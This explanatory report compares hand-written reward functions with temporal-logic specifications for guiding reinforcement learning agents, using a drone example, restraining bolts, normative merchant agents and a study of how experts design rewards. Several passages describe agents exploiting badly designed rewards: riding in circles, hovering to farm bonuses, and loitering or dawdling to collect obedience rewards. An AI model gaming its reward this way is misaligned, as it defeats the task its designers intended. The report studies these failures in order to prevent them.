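# Flexibility and ease of use in human guidance of reinforcement learning agents

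## Reward functions, temporal logic and the example used throughout

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and after every step a rule called the reward function returns a number. Over many attempts, the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total of these numbers.

A person has to program that rule. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that even a robot in the real world does not perceive reward by itself. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sees this as part of the method's appeal, because a designer can rate solutions without knowing how to produce one. The drawback is that the designer specifies only the scores, and the agent's behaviour is whatever maximises them.

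The alternative is to write a specification of the task that states exactly which sequences of events count as success. Software can then derive the reward from it. Such specifications are declarative, meaning that they describe the outcome but not how to reach it. They are usually written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about events in time. Whichever form people use, they want it to be flexible enough for many tasks and changes of mind, and easy to write, check and correct.

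This report compares the two forms using a single task. A drone must fly to point q and then to point p. It must never enter region O, and its fuel must stay above zero. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a quadcopter that takes a photograph at q and returns to its owner at p, flying around a building on the way.

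### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states S (for the drone, its position and remaining fuel) and a rule for drawing the starting state;
- a set of actions A (a velocity, up to some limit);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
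- a reward function R(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward with the same property is called Markovian.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on (some papers say rollout or trace). The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

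G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The optimal policy is the one with the highest average return. The return is averaged because both the environment and the policy may be random. A small change in the discount factor γ can greatly change the weight of distant rewards. A reward fifty steps away counts for about 60% of its value at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.5% at γ = 0.9. If every run stops after a fixed number of steps, the sum of rewards is finite even without discounting, and authors often set γ to 1.

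### Sparse rewards and shaping

The simplest reward for the drone is 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward is easy to specify correctly but hard to learn from, because an untrained drone moves more or less at random, almost never completes the whole trip, and so receives 0 for nearly everything it tries. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives a similar example of a robot arm that succeeds only after it completes a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing.

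The common remedy is reward shaping. The designer adds a second term F to the task reward R, trains the agent on R + F, and judges it by R alone. The added reward can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the failure with a version used for teaching, in which the agent loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes back and forth. Without discounting, it can repeat the trip forever.

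Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential at each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any trajectory, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so the discounted bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. This shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

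If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with each state nearer the goal, a move forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero in an endless run. In a run that ends, the term can remain, and a policy could gain by stopping in a state of high potential. Designers therefore usually set Φ to zero at every terminal state. By the theorem's converse, no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless the designer assumes more about the environment or the task reward.

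*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful robotics work had relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. The meaning of "shaping" also varies. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) reserves the word for the potential-based kind and notes that other authors use it for arbitrary changes to a reward.

### Linear temporal logic

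Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) for checking computer programs, according to *Tempus fugit* (2026), a paper on a game about the logic. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in a given state. The drone example needs four: at_q, at_p, in_O and fuel_left. A piece of code called the labelling function determines which of them hold in each state, turning a trajectory into a sequence of sets of true propositions.

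Ordinary logic has the operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). LTL adds operators for time. The table defines them at step i of a run that ends at step H, following *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026).

| Operator | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a ("next") | i is not the last step, and a holds at step i + 1 | X at_q: one step from now the drone is at q |
| F a ("eventually") | a holds at some step from i to H | F at_q: the drone is at q now or at some later step |
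| G a ("always") | a holds at every step from i to H | G ¬in_O: the drone never enters O |
| a U b ("until") | b holds at some step j from i to H, and a holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j | ¬at_p U at_q: the drone does reach q, and keeps away from p before that |

(The letter F for "eventually" has nothing to do with the shaping term F.) The whole drone task fits on one line:

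F(at_q ∧ F at_p) ∧ G(¬in_O ∧ fuel_left)

The left half is true if the drone is at q at some step and reaches p at that step or later. The right half is true if the drone is outside O and has fuel at every step.

The formula allows the drone to pass over p on its way to q, provided that it comes back to p afterwards. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, discuss the same gap for a robot that should visit a kitchen before an office, and close it with an extra "until" clause. For the drone, that clause is the last example in the table, ¬at_p U at_q. An owner who wants to prevent the early pass over p can add it, but flying over the landing spot first is probably harmless, so the shorter formula is enough here.

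LTL originally described infinite sequences, because many programs, such as operating systems, are not supposed to stop. A drone flight does stop, so describing it requires a finite version of the logic. At the last step of a finite run, "next p" is false for any formula p, because there is no next step. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) therefore also includes a "weak next", which is always true at the last step.

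The change is greater for combinations of operators. On an infinite sequence, G F at_q ("always eventually at q") describes a patrol that keeps returning to q forever. On a finite one, it means only that the drone is at q at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The choice also affects the drone's fuel clause, G fuel_left. A drone that burns fuel at every step and never refuels cannot satisfy this clause forever, but over a single flight the clause is an ordinary requirement.

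Researchers in reinforcement learning use both versions. Bacchiani prefers finite sequences because training episodes end at a fixed step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) argues for infinite ones because the usual discounted return treats each run as an endless trajectory. The finite version is the natural choice for the drone, whose trip has a definite end.

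### Following a formula with an automaton

A formula is true or false of a complete run, but the agent has to act before the run ends. The software therefore needs to track what the drone has done and what it still has to do, which it can do with an automaton. An automaton has a finite number of states, including one starting state and some accepting states, and a transition rule that takes the current state and the propositions now true and returns the next state. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) cites the standard result that every LTL formula over finite sequences has an equivalent automaton whose rule always returns exactly one next state. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state when the run ends.

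The drone's automaton has four states. In the table, "safe" is short for ¬in_O ∧ fuel_left.

| Automaton state | What remains of the formula | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for q (start) | F(at_q ∧ F at_p) ∧ G safe | "Heading for p" once at_q is true; "failed" if not safe |
| Heading for p | F at_p ∧ G safe | "Done" once at_p is true; "failed" if not safe |
| Done (accepting) | G safe | "Failed" if not safe |
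| Failed | false | No way out |

Suppose the drone takes off, reaches q, clips a corner of O and then lands at p. The automaton moves from "heading for q" to "heading for p" and then to "failed", where it stays even after the drone lands at p.

The middle column shows a second way to keep the record. Bacchiani rewrites the formula after every step, keeping only what the rest of the run must still fulfil, and pairs this remainder with the drone's state. For the drone, the two methods are equivalent, with one remainder for each automaton state. Toro Icarte and colleagues attach rewards to such an automaton and call the result a reward machine.

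LTL in its original form is defined over infinite sequences, which have no last step at which to check the automaton's state. Its formulas therefore translate into ω-automata, which accept or reject a run based on which states recur infinitely often.

### The drone task as a hand-written reward

An engineer who wrote the reward by hand might produce something like this for each step:

r = 10·A + 20·B − 5·C − 20·D + 0.5·E − 0.1

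- A is 1 on the step when the drone first reaches q, and otherwise 0.
- B is 1 on the step when it reaches p after having been at q, which ends the run.
- C is 1 on every step inside O.
- D is 1 if the fuel runs out, which also ends the run.
- E is the number of metres by which the step brought the drone closer to its current target, q at first and p later.
- The final 0.1 is a small charge for time.

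The numbers are invented, but the structure is typical, and it contains three things that the formula does without.

The weights are the most visible of these. Suppose that the direct route to q crosses O for three steps and that the way round takes forty steps more. Leaving discounting aside, the progress term E adds up to the same total on both routes, so the choice depends on the penalties for being in O and for each step taken. If these are 5 points and 0.1 points per step, crossing loses 15 points and the detour's extra steps lose 4, so the best policy goes round. If the engineer had set the penalty for O at 1 point, crossing would lose only 3, and the best policy would fly straight through the building. Even a penalty of 5 is too low on some maps. If the detour took 200 extra steps, it would lose 20 points, and the best policy would again cross O. Under the formula, a run that enters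 O fails, however long the detour is.

The reward also depends on the drone's history. When the drone is halfway between q and p, it should fly to p if it has already visited q and to q if it hasn't, but its position and fuel may be identical in the two cases. A, B and E all depend on whether it has visited q, so the reward is not Markovian in position and fuel alone. The engineer has to add a marker to the state, 0 before the visit to q and 1 after it, and write the code that updates it. In the logical version, the automaton's state is the marker, and software can build the automaton from the formula.

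The engineer also has to decide on partial credit. The formula is equally false for a drone that never leaves the ground and for one that runs out of fuel a metre short of p. A and E distinguish such runs during training, and both need careful wording. If A gave 10 points for every step at q instead of only for the first arrival, a drone with a hundred steps left could hover there and collect 1,000 points, compared with 20 for finishing the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also distinguishes repeated bonuses, which favour longer runs, from a one-time bonus at a milestone, which avoids the accumulation but can still change which trajectories score best.

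Potential-based shaping could safely replace both terms. A suitable potential is minus half the distance still to fly, measured through q to p if the marker is 0 and straight to p if it is 1. The potential is zero wherever a run ends, including at a crash. Ng and colleagues did something similar in a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They added the flags collected so far to the state and based the potential on how many remained. The engineer still has to think of the potential and notice that it must depend on the marker as well as the position.

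The learner benefits from memory and partial credit whether the person writes a reward function or a formula. With a formula, a compiler can add them instead of the person, and the one that Jothimurugan and colleagues built derives both from the specification. In either case, the person must still write the labelling function, deciding how near to q counts as "at q" (Jothimurugan and colleagues use a distance of less than one unit along every axis) and where the boundary of O runs. If that code makes the building two metres too small, a flight through its outer wall will count as avoiding O under both the formula and the hand-written reward.

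## What flexibility and ease of use mean for human guidance

People can guide a learning agent without writing a reward function or a formula. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term "human guidance" for less direct input, such as judging an agent's actions as it performs them or choosing the better of two behaviours. More broadly, the term covers anything a person supplies to direct the agent, including reward functions and specifications.

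Guidance can be flexible in four ways. It may cover many tasks, it may bind the agent more or less strictly, it may come from people other than the agent's builder, and it may allow changes after training. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### The range of tasks

Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, compare how many behaviours rewards and temporal formulas can specify. In an environment with n states and m actions, a Markovian reward can pick out at most mⁿ behaviours, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. Their test world is a grid of 25 cells in which a robot can move in four directions or stay put, so the limit is 5²⁵ behaviours, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Temporal formulas can specify infinitely many tasks, because "visit the charger exactly once", "exactly twice" and so on are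 all different tasks.

The count somewhat overstates the advantage of formulas, because it holds the state fixed. The marker in the drone example doubles the number of states, and further markers raise the limit again. Wang and colleagues also concede that LTL cannot express the ordinary task of maximising a total. An owner who wants the drone to deliver as many parcels as possible in a day can write a reward for that, but not an LTL formula.

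### Binding force

The rule that the drone must stay out of region O can bind the agent in three ways.

- As an objective, the rule contributes to the score and competes with everything else in it. The 5-point penalty in the hand-written reward works like this, and a detour of 200 steps outweighs it.
- As a constraint, the rule excludes policies. If every route to q crosses O, no policy is acceptable.
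- As advice, the rule affects only where the agent looks first while it is learning. The finished policy may cross O if that earns a higher return.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use LTL for advice. In their grid world, the agent loses 1 point for an ordinary move and 10 for a move onto nails, and it gains 1,000 for reaching a red door with a key. A helpful person might advise it to get the key, then go to the door, and always avoid nails:

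F(at_key ∧ X F at_door) ∧ G ¬at_nail

Treating the second half as a constraint could exclude the best policy. A move onto nails loses 9 more points than an ordinary move, so crossing them gives a higher score whenever going around takes more than nine extra moves.

The method modifies R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, recording where each action leads from each state and what it earns. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not tried enough times in a given state earns the maximum reward. In practice, it heads for the nearest such "unknown" action. Advice changes which one it heads for:

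1. Software translates the formula into small automata, here one for the key and the door and one for the nails.
2. It finds the transitions that lead towards an accepting state. At the start, the useful one in the first automaton requires at_key to be true.
3. A "background knowledge function", which a person writes or the agent learns, estimates how many moves it will take to make a proposition true after each possible action. In the grid world, this is the horizontal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. If the key is three cells to the right, the estimate is 2 for moving right and 4 for moving left.
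4. The same function flags actions that would break the advice for good, such as a step onto nails.
5. The agent plans a route to the unflagged unknown action with the lowest estimate. It turns to flagged actions only when it can reach no others.

If the agent steps on a nail anyway, the second automaton has no valid next state. The software then restores its previous state, so the advice to avoid nails still applies for the rest of the run.

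When the training budget runs out, the algorithm computes the best policy from the model without using the advice. Bad advice therefore wastes time by sending the agent to the wrong places first, but it cannot rule out the best policy, because the agent keeps exploring until it can reach no more unknown actions, whatever the advice. In a deterministic world, a single try shows exactly what an action does, so with enough moves the model is complete and the policy computed from it is optimal. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved this only for deterministic worlds, but they expect a near-optimal result in random ones.

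Their experiments fit the theory. On a grid of 25 by 50 cells, even an agent given deliberately bad advice (to visit every nail) eventually found the best policy. Good advice produced a decent policy early on but did not always speed up the rest of the learning. Plain R-MAX started badly but reached the optimum sooner than agents advised to get the key, or to get the key and then go to the door. This is because exploring nearby cells completes the model faster than travelling to promising ones.

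Advice mattered more on ten random maps, each with four rooms in a row. Nails, walls and holes each had a one-in-nine chance of appearing in any cell of a room, and falling into a hole ended the run with a loss of 1,000 points. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to collect keys and go to doors was not enough either, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked better, and combining the two kinds worked best.

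The guarantee would be unwelcome for a real drone because it depends on eventually trying every reachable action, including the flagged ones. A drone advised to "avoid O" would sooner or later fly into the building during training. That is harmless in a simulator, but the owner of a real drone needs a constraint.

### Who gives the guidance

In the drone example, one engineer chose the state, the reward and the labelling function. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) splits these roles between the agent's builder and an authority that wants to restrict what the agent learns. The name comes from the Star Wars films, in which owners fit droids with restraining bolts to limit their behaviour.

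One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It has access to its own position and the locations of the items and people, and it receives a reward for each delivery. Without the bolt, it learns to take any item to any person by the shortest path. The authority wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. These rules depend on who the guests are, how old they are and what they have already had. The bolt detects this information through its own sensors, since the robot does not perceive it.

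A bolt consists of a labelling function and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each containing a formula and the reward for satisfying it. At every step:

- the bolt's sensors determine which of its propositions are true;
- the automaton for each formula moves to its next state;
- the agent receives the automaton states and treats them as part of its own state;
- for each automaton in an accepting state, the agent receives rᵢ on top of its usual reward.

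De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, point out that the agent's builder needs to provide only one spare variable for the automaton states to accommodate any bolt. The agent never sees the propositions, so the robot doesn't learn that a guest is 15, only that taking beer to a certain seat does not bring the extra reward.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state can find the best policy for the combined rewards. Their proof omits the hidden facts from the prediction of the next step, which is valid only if those facts add nothing to what the agent can already predict from its own state and the automaton's. The party experiment had two guests in fixed, known places, so the robot could learn the rule for each seat. If the guests swapped seats between parties, the robot could not tell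 whom to refuse.

This separation lets the authority use one restraining bolt with several agents. In the video game Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the authority required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to an agent that could only move its paddle and to one that could also shoot. Both learned to clear the columns in that order, each with its own policy. The authority's sensors can still be wrong. In *Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021), classifiers estimate the probability of each proposition, and these probabilities help to determine the reward.

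A restraining bolt acts as an objective, since the agent weighs rᵢ against its other rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues let the authority choose the size of rᵢ, which requires knowing roughly how large the agent's own rewards are. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found a case in which no size of rᵢ works.

They wanted agents to follow social, legal and ethical norms, many of which are conditional. Their example is a merchant who gathers ore and wood to sell at a market but must not take wood from trees:

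G(at_tree → ¬extract)

The arrow means "if … then". The formula is true of any run so far in which the merchant has taken no wood, even if there was no tree in sight. The bolt therefore gives a reward at every step of an obedient run, and the merchant can get more reward by making the run longer. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the researchers' account for general readers, gives a driving example. A car rewarded for obeying the rule to stop when pedestrians are at a crossing is also rewarded when there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to dawdle.

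In the numerical example, the merchant gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers, with γ = 0.9. If it also gets a reward r for obeying the norm, obeying is better than taking the wood only if r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.1. But the merchant can also loiter in an area controlled by bandits, collecting r for 15 steps until the run ends with a 50-point penalty. Finishing the trip is better than loitering only if r is less than about 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions.

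Neufeld and colleagues' solution, the normative restraining bolt, punishes violations instead. Its formula, F(at_tree ∧ extract), describes the offence, and the merchant loses points each time it commits one. Loitering now earns nothing, so in the same example any penalty above 103.1 points is enough. The software resets the automaton after each offence so that it can penalise later ones too.

Separate penalties can also handle a norm that applies only after the agent has broken another. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a bandit area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. But Neufeld and colleagues found their penalties by trial and error, which is much like tuning a hand-written reward. Changing the norms also meant retraining the agent.

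### Changes after training

Editing a formula does not change an agent that has already learned from it. If the drone's owner decides it should visit p before q, the new formula, which begins F(at_p ∧ F at_q), takes seconds to write. But the trained drone still flies to q first, and the owner has to retrain it unless it has learned to follow new formulas in general.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents a way to avoid some of this retraining, using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). The agent keeps a separate table for each norm, which estimates how many future violations will follow from each action in each state, with later violations counting for less. Another table covers the agent's own task. The agent picks the action with the best weighted sum of the values in these tables, so the authority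 can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero.

In a test, the merchant was not allowed to take wood at first, but from step 15 it had permission to take one piece. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again.

The authority can switch only norms the agent has already learned. The tables also describe the future under the policy learned with the full set of norms, so after the authority suspends a norm, the agent's choices may not be the best for those that remain.

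The 2025 method, the ordered normative restraining bolt, also removes the trial-and-error tuning. The authority ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. In one case, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding bandit areas. The algorithm gave the more important norm the smaller penalty, 15.5 points compared with 57.5, which someone tuning by hand might not have tried. The merchant went through one bandit area because it had no other way to the market, but avoided a second one that would have led to more resources.

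The computation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for two norms on a small grid. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of states.

In 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replaced the tables with neural networks and moved to the video game Pac-Man. They also gave up the strict ranking. If avoiding collisions ranks above everything else, the best policy for a self-driving car is to stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They rate each policy with a sum instead:

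ζ = (average game score ÷ highest possible score) + Σᵢ b^w(i) · (1 − violations of norm i ÷ most possible violations)

Here w(i) is the importance level of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms, and a person chooses b. A very large b comes close to a strict ranking. With b = 10, the value in the main search, a norm at level 2 counts ten times as much as one at level 1.

A search program then looks for penalties that give a high ζ. It tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five agents for each combination. Some sets required 20 million training steps per agent. That took about five hours per agent on one processor core, or roughly 2,500 core-hours per set.

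The penalties reduced violations but also lowered scores. With a norm against eating ghosts, one type of agent went from about 3.7 violations per game to fewer than 0.01, while its average score fell from 1,490 to 869. Neufeld and colleagues combined the task and all the penalties into a single reward so they could use standard software. This approach handles a much larger environment, but it lacks the separate estimates that made it possible to suspend a norm without retraining.

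### Ease of use as low design effort

Guidance is easy to use if it requires little design effort, meaning the time, skill and trials people need to write, check and correct it. Design effort does not include computing time. The Pac-Man search uses a lot of computing time but saves people from trying penalties by hand. Zhang and colleagues observe that trainers may lack the training and skill to write a reward function, and that there is a trade-off between how much information a form of guidance provides and how much effort it takes.

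In the study by Wang and colleagues, trainers watched a simulated robot move on the 25-cell grid and clicked one button for a good move and another for a bad one. The grid contained a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. The trainers didn't write any rewards or formulas. The robot already had a model of how its world worked, but it had to infer which LTL formula the trainer had in mind.

The method starts with a list of simple candidate formulas, such as F at_table. At each step, it picks an action that is right under about half of the remaining formulas, so that either answer from the trainer narrows the list. A formula that conflicts with the trainer's click gets a strike, and the method keeps those with the fewest strikes. Counting strikes, instead of removing a formula at the first conflict, allows for some mistaken clicks.

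To teach a complex task, the trainer breaks it into a series of simpler ones, describes each in plain English, and teaches them in order. The software builds new candidates from the formulas it has already learned. For a patrol between the table and the fridge, the most common series was "go to the table", "go to the fridge", "go to the table and then the fridge" and finally the patrol itself.

Wang and colleagues recruited 20 trainers online for simple tasks and another 20 for complex ones. Of 14,505 clicks, 32.7% were wrong. Even so, at least 60% of the trainers succeeded on each of the five complex tasks.

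Success meant a similarity of 0.9 or more between the learned formula and the intended one, and this threshold is too lenient for safety rules. Similarity is the share of moves under the learned formula that a perfect trainer would approve. "Reach the charger" and "reach the charger without touching the table first" have a similarity of 0.98, because they lead to nearly the same action everywhere. A robot could therefore meet the threshold without learning to avoid the table.

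In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) precisely define what it means to write and check an objective, to compare how well non-experts do both. Their definitions apply to deterministic environments and cover two kinds of objective, reward functions and goals. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and the best plan is the shortest one that achieves it.

- The specification problem is to find an objective under which a given target trajectory is optimal. An objective that achieves this is correctly specified, and any other is misspecified.
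- The prediction problem is to decide whether a given trajectory is optimal under a given objective.
- A correct objective is underspecified if other trajectories are optimal too.
- It is overspecified if the target is the only optimal trajectory but a smaller objective would also single it out. The size of a goal is its number of facts. The size of a reward function is the number of pairs of a fact and an action that have a non-zero reward.

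Suppose the drone should take a photograph at q and then fly to p, passing north of a building between them. The southern route is equally long, and there are no other ties.

| Goal | Verdict |
|---|---|
| at_p | Misspecified: the shortest plan skips the photograph |
| photo_taken, at_p | Correct but underspecified: the drone may pass on either side |
| photo_taken, at_p, passed_north | Correct, with one optimal trajectory |
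| photo_taken, at_p, passed_north, camera_used | Overspecified: the last fact follows from the first |

Being "correct" in this sense is a weak requirement. Rani and colleagues prove that some reward function is correct for any possible trajectory that never repeats a state, but the one in their proof gives zero reward everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so this reward function counts as correct but gives the agent no guidance toward the target.

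Rani and colleagues warn that underspecification can lead to unexpected behaviour, but it can also be deliberate. The drone's LTL formula allows many trajectories because its owner does not care which way the drone goes round the building. The error to look for in this case is a formula that allows a trajectory the owner would reject.

### The case for declarative specifications

The argument reconstructed below draws on claims from many papers, none of which gives it in full. It has five premises, and its conclusion is that declarative specifications are easier to use and more flexible than hand-written rewards.

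1. Hand-written rewards are costly and often wrong. Rani and colleagues assert this, citing research by Knox and colleagues on engineers who design rewards by trial and error, and by Booth and colleagues on mistakes that even experts make. In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues add that manual rewards are inadequate for complex systems of norms.

2. A compiler can take over the numerical work. De Giacomo and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to build the automaton states and assign the rewards without a systematic method, except in very simple cases. Their own method still leaves the size of each reward to a person. The ranking and search methods of 2025 and 2026 automate more of this, although someone must still choose b.

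3. The meaning of the formula survives compilation. De Giacomo and colleagues support this with theorems showing that the best policy for the compiled problem is also best for the original formulas and their rewards. This is weaker than a guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formulas. With a reward of 50 points in the merchant example, taking the wood earns more than obeying the norm, and the theorems still hold.

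4. People can write and check the formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues describe temporal logic as an "intuitive and convenient" language for rewards, but they did not test it on users. The trainers in Wang and colleagues' study never had to read or write a formula, so their success does not support this premise.

5. The formulas are cheap to change. Neufeld and colleagues come closest to asserting this in their 2025 paper, but only for switching norms that the agent has already learned. For other edits, the new formula may be cheap to write and still require a full training run.

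## Why hand-written reward functions are hard to get right

The case for declarative specifications starts from the premise that hand-written rewards take a lot of effort to write and are often wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this most directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed practitioners, trained agents on thousands of reward functions, and watched 30 experts design a reward for a small task.

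The survey covered 24 people from two large companies and two US universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching the agent after training. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had found a loophole. This supports the "costly" half of the premise, since each such trial requires a training run. The sample is small, but Booth and colleagues also cite a review of autonomous driving research in which every publication reported designing rewards by trial and error.

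### The Hungry Thirsty task

The experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a grid world of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. A run lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, under these rules:

- Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. It ends hunger for a single step.
- Drinking works only at the water. It ends thirst.
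- An agent that is not thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

The agent should go hungry for as few steps as possible. Under a good policy, it goes to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and then returns to the water.

A reward for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] gives 1 point for every step without hunger, which is exactly the task. But it is sparse because an untrained agent rarely drinks and then finds the food in time, so a designer may want to add some reward for quenching thirst.

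### Rewards that suit only one learning set-up

Learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings that a person must choose. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. Practitioners often treat the discount factor γ as another. An engineer who tests reward functions with only one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters may choose a reward function that works well with those but badly with others.

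Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfit if another reward r₂ does worse than r₁ on the true task under the set-up used for reward design, but better across a wider range of set-ups.

To see how common this might be, they gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. Removing reward functions that plainly favour staying at the water left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 2,000 runs and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, repeated the training, and compared the two rankings of the reward functions. To compare algorithms, they used 107 reward functions written by the experts in their later study.

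They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Set-ups compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Six pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

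Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the two set-ups agree on which of two rewards is better in about 53.5% of cases, barely more than chance. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. Its agents averaged between 43 and 51 steps without hunger per run with γ = 0.8, but no more than about 10 with γ = 0.99.

These correlations need careful interpretation because a low score can mean that the agent learned slowly, not that the reward was wrong. For some rewards, changing γ also changes which policy is best. With only ten agents per reward, chance accounts for part of the disagreement, but not for the extreme cases. Booth and colleagues repeated the training for those cases another 1,000 times and got the same outcome.

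How well a reward worked also depended on the learning algorithm. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] produced about 46 steps without hunger per run with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. For A2C and PPO, the best of all 107 rewards was the simple [0, 0, 1, 1].

This means an engineer who changes the algorithm may have to redo work on the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the true task and one that can be adjusted to help the agent learn. The drone's formula and compiler separate these roles in much the same way, but an engineer can also separate them without formal logic.

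### What the experts wrote

The 30 experts came from four US research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 22 were graduate students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train and watch agents. Each earned $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 worked on the 4 × 4 grid.

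Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid for a layout if its best policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners (4 of 12 on the large grid and 10 of 18 on the small one). The program placed food and water at random each time a participant trained an agent, so a reward could look right in every trial and still fail in a layout that had not come up.

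All but one of the experts (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Most of the invalid rewards therefore came from people who added to a reward that already worked. The experts tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Half of them explained at least one change by pointing to an error they had noticed, so they were not only guessing.

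The study also reports that, of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of each person's rewards, using three algorithms with standard settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if an earlier attempt beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs (4 per run) with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for instance, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the first gave about 28 steps without hunger per run and the second 0.2.

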